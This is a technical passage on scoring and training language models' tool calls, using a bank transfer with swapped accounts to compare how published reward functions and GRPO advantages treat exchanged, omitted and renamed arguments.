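| Amount of $250 | 0 | 2 of 3 | $4,750, $1,150 | Argument grounding |
| Both accounts left out | 0 | 1 of 3 | $5,000, $900 | Structural completeness |

The separate comparison with the reference would catch the exchange but wouldn't identify it as an exchange. Across all the experiments, retries raised the share of calls that passed every stage from 43.8% to 58.6%, while the average F1 against the references rose only from 0.511 to 0.540. Exchanges could explain part of that gap, and so could calls to the wrong tool, since the first stage accepts any tool on the list.

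A fourth stage would identify wrong keys by running the short script suggested earlier, which looks for missing reference values under other keys. It would report misplaced values separately from values that appear nowhere in the call. This stage needs a reference call, so it suits a benchmark better than a live system.

The report should count calls with errors as well as misplaced values, because swapping two keys misplaces two values. It should also separate silent errors from loud ones. A single average, like the one *The Structured Output Benchmark* reports, can't show either distinction.

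Finally, evaluators need to choose which calls to count in the error rate. A model can't make a schema-valid exchange if the call has only one argument or if every key requires a different type. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test calls have two keys that could accept each other's values, and the model exchanges six pairs. Its error rate is 0.6% of all calls but 3% of those 200. A bank whose main tool is `transfer` should plan for the 3%, because most of its calls allow the mistake.

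## How training penalises a wrong key

A developer who finds that a model exchanges the accounts in 3% of transfers can try to train it to stop. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference calls. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own calls, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring calls more likely. Published reward functions differ widely in how they score an exchange, and some give it a higher score than errors that a validator would catch.

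### Learning from reference calls

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the reference call, given the request and the tokens before it. It does this by reducing the loss:

loss = -(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the reference call, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second, and so on. In the earlier example, the model gives "savings" a probability of 0.60 as the first account and "checking" 0.36. The "savings" token then adds about 0.51 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99, it would add only 0.01, and at most 0.01 of the probability would be left for "checking".

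A low average loss can hide the problem. If the call has 30 tokens and the model is almost certain of the other 29, the average loss is only 0.017 per token, even though a model sampling from these probabilities would start with the wrong account more than a third of the time. A developer has to count the exchanges to know whether fine-tuning has stopped them.

*BioTool* measured how fine-tuning changed the errors of four small models. It trained them on four fifths of its 7,040 pairs of requests and calls and tested them on the other 1,408. The table shows the share of test requests on which a call failed and contained the given error.

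| Model | Wrong value, before | Wrong value, after | Missing parameter, before | Missing parameter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.2% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.3% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 1.8% | 14.4% | 1.1% |

Wrong values fell by at least four fifths for every model, but the researchers didn't count wrong keys separately. Much of the improvement probably came from the models learning the databases' vocabulary. In one of the researchers' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "goat" as the species, while the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B wrote "capra_hircus", the name the database accepts.

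The table also covers only calls that failed, so it leaves out silent errors. After fine-tuning, 97.8% of Qwen3 4B's calls ran and returned data, but only 42.4% returned exactly the same data as the reference call. Some of the differences are harmless, and others could come from a value placed under the wrong key.

Fine-tuning helped less with unfamiliar tools. When none of the functions in the test set appeared in the training set, Qwen3 4B's exact-match rate was 25.7%. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its own transfer tool, the model may place values less accurately in a tool the bank adds later.

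### The reward for an exchanged transfer

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring the model's own calls. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compared many such rules. Their main one adds up three scores:

- **Tool names:** the number of names that the reference and the model's output share, divided by the number of different names in the two together.
- **Keys:** the same fraction for the keys of each reference call and the model's matching call, added up over the reference calls.
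- **Values:** the number of reference keys under which the model wrote the right value.

If there are several calls, a program pairs them in the way that gives the highest total. It then puts the total on a scale from -3 to 3:

correctness reward = 6 × (names + keys + values) ÷ S - 3

S is the highest possible total, which is 1 for the names, plus 1 for each reference call, plus 1 for each key in those calls. For the transfer, S is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

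| Call | Names | Keys | Values | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Accounts exchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| `amount` left out | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 3.67 | 1.4 |
| `from_account` renamed `source_account` | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The exchange earns the lowest reward of the four. A bank would want this, because the exchange is the only one of the three errors that a validator would accept. But the reward function doesn't account for whether a validator would accept an error. The exchange ranks last only because it makes two values wrong, while each of the other errors affects one.

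The penalty for swapping two values shrinks as the number of keys in a call grows. With n keys, a swap lowers the score by 12 ÷ (n + 2) points, which is 2.4 points for the three-key transfer but only 1 point for a call with ten keys. The harm doesn't shrink in the same way, since a transfer with seven extra settings still sends the money in the wrong direction.

Qian and colleagues also give a format reward of 1 if the response contains the required sections in the right order, and 0 if it doesn't. An exchanged transfer in the right format earns 1.6 in total. A correct transfer in a response that lacks the required reasoning section would earn 3, so the right values count for more than the right format. The researchers also tried shrinking the correctness reward to a scale from -1 to 1. The totals would then be 1.2 and 1, so the exchanged transfer would score higher than the correct one.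 Accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard fell by 1.2 to 6.7 percentage points for all three models they tested this way.

Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, use a simpler reward for a single call:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tool name + 0.5 × arguments

The arguments score is the fraction of reference arguments with the right value, reduced by a quarter for each argument that isn't in the reference. An all-or-nothing alternative, in the style of *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), gives 1 if every tool name and argument is right and 0 otherwise.

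| Reward | Correct | Accounts exchanged | `amount` left out | `from_account` renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Laskar and colleagues | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards depend on a reference call, so a reference with the accounts swapped would teach the model to swap them.

### From rewards to training

A reward of 0.6 may look like encouragement, but its effect depends on the model's other attempts at the same request. All of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each request several times. A program then converts each reward r into an advantage:

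advantage = (r - μ) ÷ (σ + η)

μ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation, and η is a constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a limit on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

Qian and colleagues used four attempts per request. The table compares their reward with the all-or-nothing reward for three possible groups of four attempts, ignoring η and assuming every attempt has the right format.

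| Four attempts | Reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if `amount` left out | Advantage if exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 3 exchanged | All-or-nothing | 1.73 | | -0.58 |
| | Qian and colleagues | 1.73 | | -0.58 |
| 1 correct, 1 omission, 2 exchanged | All-or-nothing | 1.73 | -0.58 | -0.58 |
| | Qian and colleagues | 1.63 | 0 | -0.82 |
| 1 omission, 3 exchanged | All-or-nothing | | 0 | 0 |
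| | Qian and colleagues | | 1.73 | -0.58 |

Partial credit makes no difference in the group with one correct call and three exchanges, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between the rewards. A gap of 2.4 has the same effect as a gap of 1.

In a group of one correct call, one omission and two exchanges, the omission's partial-credit reward of 1.4 equals the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The all-or-nothing reward discourages all three wrong calls equally.

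When no call is correct, the all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from. With partial credit, a call that omits the amount gets the same advantage against three exchanges as a correct call would. The model therefore learns to leave out the amount, at least until it writes some correct calls for the same request. For a bank this is still an improvement, because the omission causes a visible error.

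GRPO can also concentrate the update on the token that matters. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all four attempts begin with the same text up to the first account, the pushes on that text roughly cancel out. The attempts first differ at the account name. There, the one correct call pushes "savings" up with a weight of 1.73, and the three calls that exchange the accounts push "checking" down with a combined weight of 1.73. If a model reasons before it writes the call, its attempts will usually differ much earlier, so training will also change parts of the reasoning that had nothing to do with the accounts.

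Rare swaps are harder to train away. If a model swaps the accounts in 1% of its attempts, only 3.9% of groups of four attempts contain a swap, as do 14.9% of groups of 16. The other groups provide no direct information about this error. A model that misunderstands a key called `payer` and always swaps the values will get the same reward for every attempt in a group, so every advantage will be zero. No reward function can fix that unless the model sometimes gets the call right or makes a different mistake.

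### Whether partial credit helps

Qian and colleagues tested the value of partial credit by training three models with their usual reward and with a coarser one that gave correctness credit only if the whole set of calls matched the reference. The table shows the results on the Berkeley leaderboard. "Calls" is the score on one group of tests that compare the model's calls with a reference, and "declining" is how often the model rightly made no call when none of the tools was relevant.

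| Model | Overall, partial | Overall, coarse | Calls, partial | Calls, coarse | Declining, partial | Declining, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.2% | 36.7% | 78.0% | 76.4% | 56.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0% | 51.4% | 81.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1% | 36.0% | 74.4% | 52.0% | 62.2% | 61.9% |

The researchers conclude that finer rewards lead to better training, and the overall scores support this. But an exchange would lower the score for calls, and partial credit raised that score by only about two points for each Qwen model. The small Qwen model gained mostly by learning when not to call a tool. For Llama, partial credit raised the score for calls by 22 points, which could reflect fewer exchanges, fewer invented keys or both.

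### Credit that depends on the tool

Adding up separate scores can reward a call to the wrong tool. Suppose the bank also has a tool called `schedule_transfer` with the same three keys, and the model calls it with all three values in the right places. The formula of Qian and colleagues gives this call no credit for the tool's name but full credit for its keys and values. The total reward is 1.8, three times the reward for an exchange with the right tool.

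*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving credit in stages. A call earns 0.4 if the tool is right, another 0.3 if the set of keys is also exactly right, and a final 0.3 if every value is right too. The call to `schedule_transfer` earns nothing. Ignoring a small format term, the exchanged transfer earns 0.7 and the transfer without an amount earns 0.4.

The exchange therefore scores higher than the omission, the reverse of their order in *ToolRL*. In a group with one omission and three exchanges, each exchange gets an advantage of 0.58 and the omission gets -1.73. Training would then encourage the model to make exchanges, which the bank's software carries out, instead of omissions, which it rejects. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because an exchange always earns the credit for its keys and an omission never does.

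The staged reward nevertheless led to higher benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with three rewards on the 4,000 examples from *ToolRL*. They tested it on the Berkeley leaderboard and on API-Bank, which has 73 tools and three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | API-Bank | Berkeley leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| *ToolRL* | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| *MATCH* | 66.7% | 59.6% |

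The researchers then added a schedule that concentrates each round of training on requests near the limit of the model's ability, plus some harder ones. This raised the scores for their reward to 72.2% and 62.9%. The schedule estimates a request's difficulty from the model's rewards, so a request on which the model always swaps the accounts would look easier than one on which it always leaves out the amount. The schedule might therefore give the model less practice on requests where it swaps the accounts.

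In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the schedule but removed the credit for values, so that an exchanged transfer earned as much as a correct one. Accuracy on API-Bank fell only from 72.2% to 69.5%. It fell from 62.6% to 45.8% on the hardest level but improved slightly on the other two. A reward that ignores exchanges can evidently still produce a fairly good benchmark score. Increasing the weight on values to 0.6 gave 69.3%, the lowest accuracy of the seven combinations they tried.

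### A small bonus for the right values

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, have the model's calls run during training. They built 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, including one for a bank with accounts, transfers and balances. Their reward has five parts:

- up to 0.5 for validity: whether the tool exists, the required parameters are present with suitable types, and the call runs without an error
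- up to 0.5 for coverage: whether the calls include every reference step in a workable order, judged by the tools' names and keys
- up to 0.2 for choosing tools that appear in the reference
- up to 0.1 for matching the reference values
- a deduction for making too many calls

The researchers added the bonus for values because a call with the right keys and the wrong values would otherwise get full credit for coverage. Even with the bonus, an exchanged transfer that runs scores 1.23 out of 1.3. The transfer without an amount scores only 0.37, since it fails two of the three validity checks and gets no credit for coverage.

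The 0.07 difference in reward can still be enough to teach the model which way to send the money. If a group contains only correct and exchanged transfers, standardising the rewards produces the same advantages as a large difference would. Without the bonus, both calls would earn 1.2 and the model would learn nothing about which way to send the money.

Other errors in the group weaken this effect. The table shows the advantages for a group with one correct call, one exchange and two omissions.

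| Reward | Correct | Exchanged | Each omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1.73 | -0.58 | -0.58 |
| Qian and colleagues | 1.61 | -1.15 | -0.23 |
| *MATCH* | 1.51 | 0.30 | -0.90 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | 1.07 | 0.92 | -1.00 |

With the reward from *Synthesize and Reward*, training would encourage the exchange almost as strongly as the correct call. This may be temporary, because once the model stops leaving out the amount, most groups will contain only correct and exchanged calls, and the bonus will start to discourage the exchange. But if the model keeps making other kinds of error on the same requests, the signal against exchanges will stay weak.

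Running the call helps a little when the mistake makes the call fail. If the customer had only $100 in checking, the bank's server would refuse the transfer with the accounts swapped, and the reward would fall to 1.07. But a transfer that succeeds in the wrong direction gets the full validity score, because the reward doesn't compare the final balances with the correct ones.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3 4B without each part in turn to measure how much that part contributed. Removing the bonus for values lowered the score on tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, from 28.6 to 24.5, and on T-Eval, a general test of tool use, from 78.2 to 77.6. It raised the score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tests from 29.0 to 30.6. The bonus seems to be most useful in conversations with customers, although a single comparison on one model isn't strong evidence.

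### Keeping different rewards apart

When a program adds several rewards together before it standardises them, different results can produce the same advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GDPO* with two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one attempt earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Their method standardises each reward separately and then adds the standardised values, so earning both gives 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of requests.

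In tests with the rewards from *ToolRL*, this method raised average accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard from 30.2% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the 3B version. These figures are averages over five training runs. The method separates the format reward from the correctness reward, but the correctness reward still combines names, keys and values. If all the attempts have the right format, an exchange gets the same advantage as it would under GRPO, apart from the final rescaling. A developer could also reward the placement of values separately.

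Simply removing the division by the standard deviation is a riskier way to preserve the size of a gap. The 1.5B model trained this way was slightly less accurate than with ordinary GRPO, and none of its responses had the right format. Removing the division would also remove most of the effect of a small bonus like the one in *Synthesize and Reward*.

Another of their experiments suggests a different way to treat easy and hard goals. They trained a model to solve maths problems within a length limit, and it learned to keep its answers short much sooner than it learned to get them right. Lowering the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. Giving credit for brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. This raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

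For tool calls, the equivalent would be to give credit for the keys only if all the values are right. *MATCH* does the reverse, giving credit for values only if the keys are right. With this change, Qian and colleagues' formula would lower the score of the exchanged transfer from 0.6 to -0.6 and that of the transfer without an amount from 1.4 to 0.6. The exchanged transfer would no longer get credit for its valid form, but the model would also get less guidance early in training, when it may still be learning the keys.

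### When a good message hides a bad call

An agent usually finishes by telling the user what it did. If training gives the whole attempt a single reward, a well-written message can make up for a wrong call. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each attempt one reward for its tool calls and another for its final message. A language model rates the message on a five-point scale, using the user's question and the tools' results but without access to the calls.

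The reward for the calls has five parts: 0.10 for format, 0.25 for tool names, 0.15 for keys, 0.20 for values and 0.30 for making the right number of calls at the first step. The transfer with exchanged values loses only two thirds of the credit for values, so its reward is 0.87.

Suppose the bank's tool returns only "transfer complete", and the model makes two attempts:

| Attempt | Reward for the call | Reward for the message | Total |
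|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transfer, "good" message | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Exchanged transfer, "excellent" message | 0.87 | 1 | 1.87 |

Ordinary GRPO would use each attempt's total reward and encourage everything in the second attempt, including the swapped accounts. Zhan and colleagues standardise the two rewards separately and apply each only to its own part of the text. The model would then learn to write the first attempt's call and the second attempt's message.

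The method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5 7B on held-out requests from 76.6% to 79.1%, and its score on tau²-bench from 31.9% to 41.0%, averaged over three runs. The gain on the held-out requests doesn't seem to come from better arguments, because the score for matching keys and values barely changed, from 0.8350 to 0.8353, while the score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.897 to 0.916.

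The success rate can include calls with exchanged values. Zhan and colleagues count an attempt as a success if its reward for the calls is at least 0.9. The ordinary transfer with its accounts exchanged falls just short. But if the customer wants a monthly transfer and the call also has the right `start_date` and `end_date`, three of the five values are correct and the reward is 0.92, so a transfer in the wrong direction counts as a success.

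The method also gives every tool call in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent swaps the accounts in a transfer and then writes a correct rent payment, training treats both calls alike. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest combining their method with others that assign credit step by step.

### Choosing between the two methods

Findings differ on whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning works better for tool calls, but two studies found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on the Berkeley leaderboard from 42.0% to 58.4%, while fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples lowered it to 36.5%. Abdelaziz and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

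Laskar and colleagues compared the methods on six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three sets of training data. When the test requests came from the same source as the training data, fine-tuning was best in 15 of 18 cases. When they came from a different source, reinforcement learning was best in 29 of 54 cases, but its average lead over fine-tuning was less than one percentage point.

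The type of fine-tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On one test set, the 4B model gave 88.0% exact matches with LoRA, compared with 80.4% when they trained all the weights. How much the test data differs from the training data probably matters too. Fine-tuning did best in conditions close to those of a bank with thousands of checked calls to its own tools. It also needs much less computing power per example.

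These comparisons all use overall scores, so they don't show which method is better at preventing exchanges. The training data may matter more than the method. If every transfer in the data goes from savings to checking, a model can get full marks by always writing "savings" under `from_account`, without reading the request. The data therefore need similar numbers of transfers in each direction, with requests that mention the accounts in different orders.

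In a quarter of *ToolRL*'s training data, the names of tools and parameters are random, so the model has to read the descriptions to find out what belongs under each key. This is the closest *ToolRL* comes to teaching the meaning of keys directly. Training on random names should help with unfamiliar tools, but it could also make a model more likely to follow a wrong description.

That training includes only the exchanges that the model happens to write. A developer could instead create them by taking correct calls and swapping two values that would each be valid under the other's key. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, could then use each correct call and its exchanged copy as a pair. Every suitable request would then have an example of the error, however rarely the model makes it. The developer would have to leave out symmetric tools,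 for which the exchanged copy is also correct.
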